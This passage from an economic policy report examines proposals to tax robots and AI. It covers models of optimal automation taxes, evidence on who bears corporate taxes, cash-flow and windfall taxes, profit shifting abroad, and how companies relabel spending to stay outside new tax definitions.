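In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) give a different reason to slow automation down. Displaced workers take time to find new work, and they can't borrow much while they look. Suppose a claims handler on $50,000 loses her job, earns $30,000 for two years while she retrains, and then earns $50,000 again. If she could borrow, she could spread the $40,000 loss over the rest of her life. If she can't, she may have to cut her spending by 40% for two years. Her employer has no reason to consider this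 when it decides how fast to automate.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation to its optimal pace would raise welfare by 4%, far more than Thuemmel finds. Much of the benefit remains even when the government provides generous social insurance. This reason for a tax weakens as displaced workers find new jobs or retire.

A study that looks only at the long run therefore misses much of the case for a tax. Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, compare economies that have fully adjusted to a 50% improvement in automation technology. They find that the best robot tax is zero, and get the same result in a July 2026 version under its baseline assumptions. A low robot tax helps unskilled workers, who receive the revenue, but it reduces investment, and everyone else loses more than those workers gain.

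In this model, unlike in the worked example, the owners of capital lose from a robot tax. Automation equipment is part of their savings, and they can't keep the same profit by selling it abroad or moving into another business. They also earn monopoly profits, which shrink when output falls.

### Models of AI from 2026

Most of the earlier models assume that machines replace routine or unskilled workers. AI can also replace well-paid cognitive workers, which changes whom a tax would help.

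*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with cognitive and manual workers. Traditional equipment raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and AI lowers it. While cognitive workers are paid more, AI narrows the pay gap, so the best policy is to subsidise it. Once AI has lowered cognitive workers' pay enough that the government wants to redistribute towards them, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise traditional equipment.

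The paper describes the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In its equations, this happens when manual workers would be tempted to earn less to receive the support meant for cognitive workers. The paper doesn't estimate a tax rate or when the turning point will come.

Jackson and Kanik would leave AI untaxed and instead tax the workers who gain most from it, such as machine learning engineers, whose pay grows faster than the economy. The revenue would go to workers whom AI replaces. If the aim is only to keep those workers' consumption at its level before AI, the tax rate on the engineers rises at first and later falls, because their pay grows so much that a smaller share of it is enough. If the aim is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Taxing labour does no damage in this model because people work the same hours whatever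 they earn, but real engineers might work less or emigrate.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that if the government paid everyone an equal share of the revenue, a token tax would initially reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because few people own AI companies. But they subtract the tax from the owners' income and ignore any rise in token prices. If customers bear most of the tax, it reduces inequality less.

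They also expect a token tax to become less important. If AI software becomes abundant while computers and robots remain scarce, most income will eventually go to the owners of the hardware. A tax on compute or robots would then raise far more revenue than a tax on tokens.

### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for a tax because displaced workers are also customers. An employer that automates a job keeps all the savings in wages but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

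With the values they use for illustration, and a wage of $50,000, the model works like this:

- Seven identical companies can replace a worker with AI that costs $15,000, saving $35,000.
- A displaced worker makes up 30% of her lost pay through a new job or benefits. She used to spend half of the other $35,000 on the companies' products, so their sales fall by $17,500.
- The company that replaced her loses a seventh of those sales, or $2,500. The other six lose $15,000.
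- The best tax is therefore $15,000 per automated job, which doubles the cost of the AI.

Each additional job is harder to automate, so companies stop at some point. With these numbers, they automate 65% of jobs without the tax and 35% with it. A flat tax on profits wouldn't change how many jobs they automate, because it takes the same share of profit regardless.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation harms both workers and owners. In this example, the tax raises workers' average income from $27,250 to $37,750, counting those who lost their jobs. Owners' profit rises by $2,250 a year per original job if the government returns the tax revenue to them. If it keeps the revenue, they pay $5,250 in tax per original job and end up $3,000 worse off.

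The argument depends on nobody else replacing the lost spending. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the companies' products. If they spend some of it, the best tax is lower. The model also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when demand is weak. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, companies automate too little, and the best policy is a subsidy.

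The table shows who gains and who loses from the tax in each model that considers taxing machines or AI.

| Model | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Routine workers too old to switch | Non-routine workers |
| Thuemmel | Routine workers, in the middle of the pay scale | Cognitive and manual workers |
| Costinot and Werning | The government's budget | No income level, because income taxes adjust |
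| Acemoglu and colleagues | People who would otherwise be out of work | Not shown, as the model has a single household |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers who can't borrow | People who would benefit from faster automation |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Unskilled workers, at low tax rates | Owners of capital |
| Growiec and colleagues | Cognitive workers, after the turning point | Manual workers |
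| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Workers, and owners who get the revenue back | Owners who don't get it back |

Most of these models assume that the companies selling the machines earn no rent. That is reasonable for makers of ordinary factory equipment, but not for Nvidia. If Nvidia absorbs part of a tax, workers' gains and losses will both be smaller than the models predict.

### Evidence from real tax changes

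South Korea's cut in its tax credit for automation made machines more expensive, as a robot tax would. If machines and routine workers were perfect substitutes, cutting the credit by two percentage points would raise routine pay by roughly 2%. There is no good estimate of whether routine pay rose like this in South Korea. The European Union considered a robot tax but didn't adopt one (Dizikes).

Bonus depreciation, the US tax break for buying equipment, offers better evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato that compared counties where the tax break mattered a lot with counties where it mattered less. In the more affected counties, investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2%, while wages didn't change. Cheaper equipment seems to have created more jobs there than it eliminated, so a tax on all equipment could reduce employment.

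The study has limits as a guide to AI. Some of the extra jobs may have come from other counties, and an average can hide losses among the workers whom machines replaced. The tax break also covered many kinds of equipment, such as delivery trucks, that don't replace workers. AI makes county comparisons even harder, because a chip in a Virginia county can do the work of a claims handler in an Ohio county. Comparing the two counties would show the investment in Virginia but might not link it to the lost job in Ohio.

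Evidence on industrial robots is less favourable to workers. Dizikes reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot added in US manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 replaced about 3.3 workers, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. Together, the two studies support the view that a government worried about jobs should tax automation rather than all equipment.

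### Companies that adopt robots often grow

Opponents of robot taxes point out that companies tend to add jobs after adopting robots. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* cites studies that found this in Canada, France and Spain. In Japanese nursing homes, robots took over heavy tasks such as lifting patients, and fewer workers quit, so a tax on these robots would probably have hurt the staff.

But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. If an insurer with AI hires 100 people while its competitors lay off 150, a study of that insurer alone finds a gain of 100 jobs, even though the industry has lost 50. The studies that Brookings cites found that when some companies in an industry adopted robots, employment fell at those that didn't. In some cases these losses exceeded the adopters' gains, so total employment in the industry or area fell.

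The hiring at companies with robots is therefore weak evidence against a tax. Brookings' other suggestion, to help people move between jobs, doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute, because it would reduce the harm to affected workers from both displacement and a tax on machines.

### Whether tax law favours machines

Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* disputes the view of Irwin and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues that the tax system favours machines over workers. Companies have always been able to deduct wages immediately, and since the 2025 tax law they can do the same with equipment. At a tax rate of 21%, $50,000 spent on either a claims handler or a server reduces a profitable insurer's tax bill by $10,500 in the same year. Data centre buildings get worse treatment because companies must deduct their cost over decades.

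An insurer that buys AI tokens instead of servers can also deduct their cost immediately, as an ordinary business expense. It benefits from the equipment write-off only to the extent that data centres pass on their tax savings through lower prices.

Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax applies only to people, but says that workers bear it through lower pay, so it doesn't make them more expensive to hire. This depends on whether workers will accept lower pay. Suppose a claims handler won't work for less than $36,000 after tax, and taxes take 25% of her pay. The insurer would have to pay her $48,000, so it chooses AI that costs $45,000. Without the taxes, it could hire her for $36,000, which is $9,000 less than the AI. But if she would accept $27,000 after tax to keep her job, the insurer can hire her for $36,000 even with the taxes, so they don't affect its choice.

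The two sides also disagree about tax rates. Michel objects that the 5% tax rate Acemoglu and colleagues calculate for equipment largely reflects the timing of deductions. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take an average of 17% of labour income, and an estimate by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that tax rates on investment are mostly between roughly 25% and 35%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a tax on investment applies only to the return. Take a $100,000 server that each year loses $20,000 in value and has to earn investors $8,000 after tax. A 30% tax on the return raises its annual cost from $28,000 to about $31,400, or 12%. A 17% tax on pay raises the cost of a worker by 20% if she insists on the same take-home pay, but doesn't raise it if she accepts the full cut in take-home pay. Even with Michel's figures, the tax system could favour the server or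 the worker, depending on how workers respond to lower pay.

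## AI profit taxes and the share that falls on owners

A 30% tax on the return from a server makes the server more expensive to run, because the tax takes part of the $8,000 a year that investors need. A tax on rent alone would apply only to profit above $8,000, so it would not raise the cost of the server, and economists generally argue that owners would bear the whole tax.

The monopolist that sells tokens at $10 per block has no reason to raise its price when its profit is taxed, because the price that brings the largest profit before the tax also leaves the largest profit after it. The company spends $5 on each block and sells a million blocks a year, for a profit of $5 million. A 30% profit tax takes $1.5 million and leaves $3.5 million. With straight-line demand, raising the price to $11 would reduce sales to 800,000 blocks and profit to $4.8 million, of which the company would keep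 $3.36 million. It therefore keeps charging $10, and its owners lose the $1.5 million.

This argument works only if the company can deduct all its costs, including the return its investors need. Suppose that return is $1 of the $5 cost and the company can't deduct it. The company has to earn $1.43 before tax to be left with $1, so its cost per block is effectively $5.43 and its most profitable price is $10.21. Customers then bear part of the profit tax. The argument also fails if the government takes a share of profits but not of losses, or if the company can report its profits in another country.

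### Cash-flow taxes

A cash-flow tax exempts the return investors require. Under this tax, companies deduct the full cost of an investment when they pay for it, and can't deduct interest. The table applies a 30% cash-flow tax to two $100 projects, for investors who require 8% a year. One project pays $108 after a year and the other pays $162.

| | Project that pays $108 | Project that pays $162 |
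|---|---|---|
| Value today without the tax, after the $100 cost | $0 | $50 |
| Tax saved now through the write-off | $30 | $30 |
| Tax due in a year | $32.40 | $48.60 |
| Value today with the tax | $0 | $35 |
| Value today of the government's net revenue | $0 | $15 |

Because of the write-off, investors put up only $70 of their own money. The first project leaves them $75.60 after tax, still 8% more than they put in. The second leaves them $113.40, so they still go ahead. In effect, the government pays 30% of the cost of each project and receives 30% of the proceeds.

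An ordinary profit tax would let the company deduct the $100 only when the project paid off. It would take 30% of the $8 gain on the first project, leaving investors with a return of 5.6% instead of 8%. Nobody would invest in such projects until they paid $111.43, so customers would have to pay more or suppliers would have to accept less.

The US corporate tax already works partly like a cash-flow tax for chips and servers because companies can write off equipment immediately, a rule that is now permanent. But they can also deduct interest, and the two deductions together can subsidise poor investments. Under the 30% tax, a company that borrowed the $70 at 8% and deducted the interest would break even on a project that paid only $105.60. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) calls on Congress to limit interest deductions sharply. It also discusses ending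 the write-off, which would raise more money from AI companies at first but would shift the tax from rents towards the return investors need.

Raising the rate of a cash-flow tax hurts people who have already invested. Say a company wrote off $100 of chips at the current US rate of 21%, so its investors put up $79 and need $85.32 a year later to earn 8%. If Congress raises the rate to 28% before the chips bring in $108, investors get only $77.76. They can't undo the purchase, so they bear the loss. New investors deduct their costs at 28% and don't have this problem, unless they expect the rate to rise again.

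### Companies that lose money

A write-off is worth little to a developer with no profits to deduct it from. Governments usually let companies carry losses forward to later years, but often without interest, and a company that fails may never use them.

This matters most for risky projects. Suppose a $100 project has an even chance of paying $216 or nothing, an average of $108. If the government refunds 30% of the cost whatever happens, investors are no worse off than without the tax. If it refunds nothing, a successful project owes $34.80 and a failed one loses the full $100. Investors then receive an average of $90.60 for each $100 they put in, so they won't invest.

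Korinek and Lockwood say that a tax on rents must treat gains and losses equally and that this is difficult to implement. One obstacle is political, because under a 30% cash-flow tax with refunds, the government would pay $3 billion to a developer that lost $10 billion. Without refunds, the tax favours large companies over start-ups. Alphabet can deduct the losses of a failed AI project from its advertising profits, but a start-up has no other profits to deduct them from.

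### Rents, rewards for risk and luck

Under a 30% windfall profits tax that exempts an 8% return, the project that pays $162 would owe 30% of $54, or $16.20, a year later. That is worth $15 today, the same as under the cash-flow tax. But a high profit may be the reward for taking a risk on which most investors lost money.

Suppose ten developers each spend $10 billion to train a model. All have the same chance of winning the market, and the winner receives $108 billion a year later while the others receive nothing. Investors as a group spend $100 billion and get back $108 billion, earning only the 8% return they need. There is no rent, even though the winner's investors receive nearly 11 times what they put in.

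The windfall tax would take $29.2 billion from the winner, so the ten developers together would get back only $78.8 billion. If investors knew this in advance, only seven developers would find it worth entering, and customers could end up with a weaker choice of models. If the government also refunded the nine losers $3.24 billion each, the refunds would total what it collected from the winner, and all ten developers would enter.

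Now suppose only three companies have the engineers and computing power to compete. They spend $30 billion between them and expect one to receive $108 billion. Investors need only $32.4 billion of that, so most of the $108 billion is rent. The windfall tax wouldn't deter any of the three, and their owners would bear it. But the winner's accounts look the same in both cases. To measure the rent, the government would also have to know what the losers spent and how many other companies could have competed.

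A company may be lucky and earn far more than anybody expected because demand for AI grew quickly. If the government taxes that profit once, without warning, the owners bear the tax because they have already invested. But investors will expect similar taxes on the next success, and they may demand a higher return before they take another risk.

### Where the profits are in 2026

The leading model developers make no overall profit, so a windfall tax would have nothing to take. OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue (Wossnig, 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). The leading developers don't expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030, though Anthropic's target is slightly earlier.

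Chip makers and the large cloud companies are very profitable. Nvidia, for example, had operating income of $77.5 billion in one quarter. Ramzanali cites estimates that in 2025 federal tax breaks saved Microsoft $18.7 billion, Alphabet $18.4 billion, Amazon $17.4 billion and Meta $13.7 billion. He puts their effective federal tax rates at 2.4%, 7.9%, 1.4% and 3.6%, respectively. If the tax breaks explain the whole gap between these rates and 21%, the companies' US profits were roughly $100 billion, $140 billion, $89 billion and $79 billion. Much of this profit came from advertising, office software and other products that people were already buying before the AI boom.

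The low tax rates don't prove that the owners of these companies will escape tax on their AI rents. A company building many data centres would also pay little under a cash-flow tax, because it would deduct their full cost immediately and pay tax when they earned money. But the companies also benefit from other tax breaks, some of which reduce tax permanently.

It is also unclear how much of Nvidia's profit is rent. Nvidia would still have good reason to keep making its current chips if it earned far less, which suggests that much of its profit is rent. But some of that profit may be a return on risky investment, since Nvidia designed its products and built its software years before demand took off, and many other chip companies made bets that failed.

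### Profits that move abroad

A company can often move its profit without moving its staff or computers, by transferring its intellectual property rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. An AI company that sells $100 of subscriptions in a country with a 25% tax rate, and has $20 of costs there, would owe $20 of tax on its $80 profit. If its local business pays a $75 licence fee to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, the company owes $1.25 in the first country and $3.75 in the second, or $5 altogether. Customers pay the same price either way, so the $15 tax saving goes to the company's owners, and the first country has to raise more from other taxpayers or spend less.

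Tax authorities require related companies to charge each other what independent companies would charge. This price is hard to check for a leading AI model, because its developer rarely sells the rights to unrelated companies. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to follow other technology companies in using offshore tax havens. They point to bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders that would tax American companies' offshore profits more heavily when foreign governments don't tax them enough.

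The global minimum tax reduces the gain from moving profits. It sets a minimum rate of 15% in each country for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. In the example, the tax on the $75 licence fee would rise from $3.75 to $11.25, so moving its profit would save the company $7.50 instead of $15. The minimum tax exempts a modest return on payroll and physical assets, so it mostly applies to the kind of profit that comes from intellectual property.

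But the US hasn't adopted the global minimum tax. In January 2026, the countries that negotiate the rules agreed to exempt multinationals with US parent companies from the parts that let one country tax low-taxed profits in another. A country can still charge the extra tax on profits that American companies report within its borders, and the US has a different minimum tax on their foreign profits. The leading American AI companies therefore still have some reason to report profits where taxes are lower, though less than a decade ago.

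A destination-based cash-flow tax would largely remove that reason. It applies to what a company sells to customers in the country, minus what it spends on wages and purchases there. The company can't deduct payments to foreign suppliers, including its own subsidiaries, and owes nothing on exports. In the example, the company would pay 25% of $80 wherever it kept its intellectual property, because the $75 licence fee would no longer be deductible.

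An AI profit tax resembles a value-added tax that lets companies deduct wages. Korinek and Lockwood treat a consumption tax as equivalent to a tax on wages and existing wealth. This suggests that, with wages deductible, an AI profit tax would fall on economic rents and on wealth that people already hold.

Importers fear that they would bear the tax instead. At a 20% rate, an American company that could no longer deduct a $100 foreign purchase would owe $20 more. In theory, the dollar would rise by 25%, which would lower the price to $80 and leave the importer no worse off. Americans with foreign investments would lose because those investments would be worth fewer dollars. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016 but dropped it the next year, after retailers and other importers objected that the dollar might not adjust. The tax would also exempt American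 developers' sales to foreign customers, so the US would give up revenue from those sales unless it taxed them another way.

### A simulation of a country that imports AI

Wossnig simulates an economy in which machines gradually take over most work and a foreign company owns the AI. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI works alongside people in cognitive jobs. The government can tax the robots because they are in the country, and competition keeps the return on them low. The AI company charges a licence fee of 25% of the value that the cognitive part of the economy produces, or about 13% of national output. The ordinary corporate tax misses this fee because it is deductible.

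| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign owners' share of the country's capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax raises some money but doesn't fall on the licence fee, so the foreign company still collects its 13% of output and uses it to buy up the country's capital. Moving 80% of the AI servers abroad doesn't change these results, because in the long run the rent comes from the model, not the hardware. A 30% tax on licence fees would be hard to introduce because tax treaties usually cap such taxes at much lower rates.

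The 13% is an assumption, based loosely on evidence about how far companies' prices exceed their costs. Wossnig considers it cautious and thinks the rent could double if AI companies gain more market power. But in 2026 the large profits are in hardware, not models. A tax on chips could therefore take more rent today than it does in the simulation, at least until competition lowers chip prices.

The simulation also fixes the licence fee as a share of what the cognitive part of the economy produces, so it can't show whether the AI company would charge more in response to the levy. A company with market power usually passes some of a tax on to its customers, as the example of the 3% revenue tax showed. The figures for foreign ownership are also uncertain, because this version of the model lets foreigners spend their earnings only on the country's assets. If they could buy its goods as well,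 they would own less of its capital.

In a version where residents own the AI company, as in the US, the rent stays in the country and goes mostly to owners of capital. The government can then tax it through ordinary levies on wealth, dividends and capital gains.

### Measured effects on owners, workers and customers

No study has measured who bears a tax on AI profits, but many have measured who bears corporate taxes in general. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2014) studied changes in US state taxes. When a state cuts its tax, companies and workers move in, and wages and rents rise. But some companies are so much more productive in one state that they would stay there even without the cut, and their owners keep most of the savings. Suárez Serrato and Zidar estimated that about 40% of the gains went to owners, 30–35% to workers and 25–30% to landowners.

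That version estimated profits indirectly, from wages and the cost of capital. In a follow-up of the same title, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) add evidence from hiring at existing companies and from local productivity, which raises the estimate of the owners' share to about half. Workers get 25–40% and landowners 10–25%.

*Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2013) uses 6,802 changes in local business taxes in Germany. Towns can change the tax rate but not the definition of taxable profit, so the changes are easy to compare. Wages fell after tax increases but had not been falling beforehand, and workers bore about 51% of the burden. Low-skilled, young and female workers lost the most.

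In that study, wages responded more strongly at more profitable companies. This suggests that workers share in rents, for example through bonuses or union bargaining, and so bear part of any tax on them. If engineers at an AI company receive 20 cents of each dollar of rent, they may bear about a fifth of a tax on it. Gale and Thorpe (2024) added rent sharing to the Tax Policy Center's model of the US tax system to see how much it changes the distribution of the burden.

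Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers’ Earnings*, study the 2017 US tax cut, which lowered the top rate from 35% to 21% for one legal type of company, C corporations. For S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on their personal returns, the top rate fell from 39.6% to 37%, or to 29.6% for those that qualified for a new deduction. The study compares C and S corporations of similar size in the same industry. Owners received 60% of the gains, executives 8%, other highly paid workers 32% and low-paid workers nothing.

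The companies with the larger tax cuts also invested more and hired more people. A cut in a tax on pure rents wouldn't have this effect, unless the companies had been short of cash. The old corporate tax must therefore have reduced investment, either by lowering the return on it or by leaving companies with less money to spend.

Other research estimates how much of a corporate tax customers bear. In *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2020) compare the prices of individual products in US shops outside the places where the manufacturer pays the tax, so that local economic conditions don't distort the results. They find that customers bore about 31% of the tax, and that prices rose most for cheaper products and those that low-income households buy. The paper's 2023 draft raises the estimate to more than 40%, so the exact share is uncertain.

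*Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices* (Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt, 2025) finds a similar effect in Germany. A one-percentage-point increase in a manufacturer's tax rate raised the prices of its food and personal care products by an average of 0.3% within a year, and by more for products with a large market share. The effect is surprisingly large. If a product sells for €100 and yields €10 of taxable profit, the extra tax is only 10 cents, but the price rises by 30 cents. Either these companies have margins much higher than 10%, or the tax raises prices in some other way, or the estimate is too high.

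| Study | Tax | Owners | Workers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suárez Serrato and Zidar, 2014 | US states | About 40% | 30–35% | Landowners 25–30% |
| Suárez Serrato and Zidar, 2024 | US states | About 50% | 25–40% | Landowners 10–25% |
| Fuest and colleagues | German towns | Not estimated | 51% | Not estimated |
| Kennedy and colleagues | US federal | 60% | 40% | Not estimated |
| Baker and colleagues, 2020 | US states | Not estimated | Not estimated | Customers 31% |

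### The official splits

US government agencies assume that owners bear more than most of these studies find. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation assign 75% of the corporate tax to owners of capital and 25% to workers in the long run. The Treasury assigns 82% to owners and 18% to workers. None of the three assigns a share to customers. These assumptions affect reports such as CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), which estimates how federal taxes and benefits change the distribution of income.

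The split can also depend on the kind of tax change. The Tax Policy Center's *How TPC Distributes the Corporate Income Tax* assigns the whole burden to shareholders in the short run. It splits the long-run burden of a change that affects only the normal return, such as a change in write-off rules, equally between workers and owners of all kinds of capital. Under that convention, ending the immediate write-off for data centres would hurt workers more in the long run than a corporate tax rate increase that raised the same revenue.

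### Why the estimates differ, and what they mean for AI companies

Many of the studies omit a group that bears part of the tax. Suppose owners bear $50 of a $100 tax, workers $30 and customers $20. A study that omits customers would report that owners bear 62.5% and workers 37.5%. Kennedy and colleagues don't measure the effect on customers, while Baker and colleagues focus on it, so their results are more compatible than they look.

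Local taxes fall more heavily on workers and landowners than national taxes do, because a company can leave a German town more easily than it can leave the US. Toder's review of the corporate tax leaves out state and local taxes because they raise separate questions. Studies of the same kind of tax in the same country can also disagree. Dedola and colleagues study the same kind of local tax change as Fuest and colleagues, but find only small effects on wages in their sample.

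The study of the 2017 tax cut ends in 2019, before much of the new investment could have affected wages. Economists have also long disagreed about how much of the corporate tax falls on capital. Fuest and colleagues cite a 1998 survey in which public finance economists put capital's share at 40% on average, but a quarter of them put it below 20% and another quarter put it at 65% or more.

The largest AI companies differ from most companies in these studies. Kennedy and colleagues exclude publicly traded companies and those with more than $10 billion in annual sales, which rules out Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. Fuest and colleagues include some very large and foreign-owned companies, and find almost no effect on wages at those companies. They think this is because such companies can avoid the tax by moving their profits abroad.

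Owners would probably bear more of a tax on the largest AI companies' rents than the 60% that Kennedy and colleagues found for the 2017 tax cut, because that cut also affected normal returns. Highly paid engineers and executives would probably bear much of the rest. The research on retail prices is a reason for caution, because companies with large market shares raised prices more. But those companies sell products such as shampoo and lemonade, and they pay a tax that doesn't exempt the normal return on investment. A well-designed tax on rents would give an AI company less reason to raise its prices.

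### Taxing all capital income

Gordon and Patel argue that Congress should improve how it taxes capital income in general instead of singling out AI. They think an AI tax can't both slow AI down and raise a lot of money, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax.

They also worry about the national debt. They cite a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, which finds that AI could lower US federal debt in 30 years by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP, compared with current projections. But the Congressional Budget Office expects the debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, so even the best case leaves it near 126%. The reduction is largest in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the savings go to people at the top. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share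 of GDP.

Gordon and Patel's list of options includes higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. They also mention ending "step-up in basis", a rule that cancels the tax on an asset's gain when the owner dies. A founder whose shares have risen from almost nothing to $1 billion would owe $200 million at a 20% rate if she sold them. If she keeps them until she dies, nobody ever pays income tax on that gain. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill by Senator Wyden that would tax very wealthy people on such gains every year, even if they don't sell.

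A broad tax avoids the problem of deciding which profits come from AI, and investors can't escape it by moving their money from data centres to other businesses. But it also applies to the normal return on investment, so it could lower wages, as in the example of the small country. This is why Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax consumption and rents for now.

Their model also gives a reason to accept a broader tax. If the government can't tell rents from normal returns and can't raise its consumption tax any further, the best tax rate on capital is higher when rents make up part of capital income. The tax still discourages some investment, but the part that falls on rents raises revenue without doing so. The stronger the evidence that AI companies earn large rents, the better the case for a higher tax on capital income, even if nobody can measure those rents exactly.

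A tax on capital gains has an advantage over a tax on company profits, because a shareholder who lives in the US owes it wherever the company reports its profits. But only about a quarter of US corporate stock belongs to people who pay US tax on their dividends and capital gains. Foreigners, pension funds and non-profits own much of the rest. A higher capital gains tax wouldn't reach their share of AI profits, but a tax on the companies would.

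## Relabeling: what counts as a robot, a token or AI

A tax on robots, tokens or AI needs new legal definitions, whereas a tax on capital gains can use definitions of a share and a sale that courts have refined over decades. Companies can save money by staying just outside the new definitions.

An insurer can respond to a tax on AI in three ways. It can use less AI, for example by going back to older software. It can move the work to a place without the tax. Or it can relabel the AI by changing how it describes, packages or measures what it buys, without changing much of what it does. For instance, its supplier could stop selling tokens and instead sell "claims consulting" done by the same model on the same computers.

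Relabeling costs money, so companies do it only until relabeling more would cost more than it saves in tax. Suppose the insurer spends $5 million a year on AI services and owes a 10% tax on that spending. Each $1 million that it relabels saves $100,000. Its lawyers can disguise the first million for $20,000, but the second costs $60,000 and the third $90,000, because they start with the easiest contracts. The fourth would cost $130,000, so the insurer stops at three. It pays $200,000 in tax and $170,000 for relabeling. The government collects 40% of the $500,000 it expected, and the $170,000 is excess burden.

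A small insurer that spends $100,000 on AI owes $10,000 in tax. If the cheapest tax adviser charges $20,000, the insurer is better off paying the tax. The tax costs it 10% of its AI spending, compared with 7.4% for the large insurer. Competition keeps the small insurer from raising its premiums, so its owners bear the difference. Companies whose sales are easy to see are at a similar disadvantage. A developer that publishes its price per token and sends itemised bills has little to relabel, while a rival that sells AI as part of a larger product can argue about how much of the price is for AI.

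### Robots and AI

*They Took Our Jobs!*, an article from the *Illinois Law Review*, describes a simple robot tax that multiplies the number of robots a company uses by the average payroll tax it pays per employee. With a payroll tax of 7.65% and an average wage of $40,000, the company would owe $3,060 per robot. A warehouse where a single program steers 100 carts would owe $306,000 if each cart counts as a robot, but $3,060 if the whole system counts as one. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

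Existing definitions of a robot don't help much. *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (Marwala, 2018) quotes a dictionary definition that covers any machine able to do a task automatically, which includes vending machines and traffic lights. In 2017, European legislators considered a narrower definition that required a robot to act autonomously by using sensors or exchanging data, learn from experience, have a physical body and adapt to its surroundings. The table applies both definitions, and a third test that a tax on AI might use, to some hard cases.

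| | Does a task automatically | Meets the European definition | Contains a trained AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm that repeats one weld | Yes | No, it doesn't learn | Usually not |
| Dishwasher | Yes | No, it doesn't learn | Usually not |
| Spreadsheet macro that sorts claims | Yes, if software is a machine | No, it has no body | No, though AI may have written it |
| Search engine with a built-in model | Yes, if software is a machine | No, unless its servers are a body | Yes |
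| AI feature in office software | Yes, if software is a machine | No, unless its servers are a body | Yes |

The broad definition would tax restaurants for using dishwashing machines. The European one would exclude the software that replaces claims handlers and many of the robotic arms that replaced factory workers. The third test covers the software, but also spelling and grammar checkers that use trained models. Marwala asks whether Microsoft Word is a robot, since companies used to employ people to check documents.

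Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet macro, is the hardest case for a tax on AI. An insurer could pay tax once on the tokens a model uses to write such a program, then process every claim with it and owe no further tax.

Faivre and Cen find the same difficulty in defining an AI developer. A company might adapt someone else's model, or get similar results by writing detailed instructions for it. If the tax covers only large developers, the law also has to measure size by the model, the data, the computing power or the company's revenue. They expect companies to stay outside any such boundary by making minor design changes or splitting into several specialised firms.

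One proposal is to rely on what companies claim in their marketing. A company that advertises an AI product would owe tax on all its data centre activity. This works only while using the word "AI" adds more to the company's profit than the tax takes away. If the word adds $2 million a year and the tax is $3 million, the company will sell the same product as "smart assistance".

South Korea avoided these questions by cutting its tax credit for automated equipment from 3% of the cost to 1% for large companies, and from 7% to 5% for smaller ones. As *They Took Our Jobs!* points out, companies still gained when their machines qualified, so they had no reason to argue that a machine wasn't automated. But a credit does give them a reason to claim that ordinary equipment is automated.

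### How Chinese companies relabeled expenses as research

The best measurement of relabeling comes from a Chinese tax break for companies that do a lot of research. Since 2008, qualifying companies have paid 15% tax on profits instead of 25%. To qualify, they must spend at least 3%, 4% or 6% of revenue on research, depending on their size, and meet several other conditions.

A large company with revenue of 300 million yuan, profit of 20 million and research spending of 8 million would be 1 million short of the 3% threshold. If it reclassified 1 million yuan of office expenses as research, its tax would fall from 5 million yuan to 3 million.

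In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used companies' tax returns to study how companies relabeled other expenses as research. Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for the tax break, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point. The paper estimates that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled. The rest was real, and the tax break led companies to do more research.

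Companies relabeled administrative expenses as research because auditors find it hard to tell the two apart. Inventing expenses would have been riskier, since the Chinese tax authority keeps records of invoices between companies. Relabeled AI spending would probably also be hard to detect, because an invoice can prove that an insurer paid a software company $1 million, but not how much of the software was AI.

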